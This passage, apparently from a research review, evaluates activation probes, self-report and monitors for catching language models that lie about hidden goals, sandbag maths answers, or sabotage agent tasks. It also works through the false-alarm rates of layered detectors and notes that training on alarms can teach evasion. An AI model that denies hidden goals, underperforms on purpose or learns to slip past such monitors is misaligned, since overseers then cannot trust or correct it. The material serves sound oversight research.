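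Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison on the seven shared organisms, using honest answers to control questions as the negatives. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, while linear probes on single layers had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they read. The gap may not come from reading several layers, because the axial probe again had more tokens and more capacity. The chain of thought was also still in the context, and on these lies it reveals the hidden goal. When the researchers removed it and added the follow-up question, the linear ensemble's median over all eight organisms was 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe's 0.908.

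The self-report result does more to weaken the case for intermediate layers. Self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, so the model's final output separated lies from honest answers about as well as a probe with seven million parameters. This method can work even if the model always answers "Yes, I was truthful". Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 10% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer. Those probabilities separate the two cases perfectly, even though the written answers are the same. For these hidden goals, an overseer with access to output probabilities would have had little need for intermediate layers. On sabotage, however, the best probe caught more bad steps than self-report for all three of the largest agents.

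The Bird Labs organism is the best evidence that the probe responds to something other than the words. The model has the goal only when its instructions mark the user as a business customer. At a threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of the goal to business customers and 2% of its denials to free-tier users, where the denial is true. The separation is incomplete, because even on the free tier, denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745).

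The failure on the maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that context. When they put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the transcript then contained evidence against the denial, much like the contextual falsehoods the probe had trained on. A language model trained to answer questions about activations got 0.80 without the added answer. The activations evidently contained more information about the lie than the probe extracted, so a missing belief is at most part of the explanation.

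### When almost every step is innocent

Even a probe much better than most of these would produce mainly false alarms in ordinary use. If a share π of steps is bad and a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one step in 10,000 is bad, and the detector catches 90% of bad steps with a 1% false-positive rate. EFC did about this well on BashArena runs by Kimi K3, where it caught 92%. Out of a million steps, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. This means 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 112 alarms to find one bad step. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

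This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because bad steps are common in them. In the SHADE-Arena runs by Qwen3.5-397B, 22% of steps are bad, and EFC caught 73.0% of those at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

Long tasks create more chances for a false alarm. An honest SHADE-Arena run by that model has about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, 27% of honest runs would trigger at least one. They probably cluster within runs, which would lower that figure, but a system that stopped the agent at every alarm would still interrupt a lot of honest work.

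A probe that takes little compute is therefore more useful for deciding what to examine, as Anthropic's system does, than for deciding what to block. If a second detector caught 90% of the bad steps that reached it and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain per million steps, so 45% would be true. A human reviewer would still have about 181 alarms to check and would never see 19 of the 100 bad steps. These figures assume that the two detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic, although Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Using the confirmed alarms to train the model can teach it to evade the detectors instead of behaving better.
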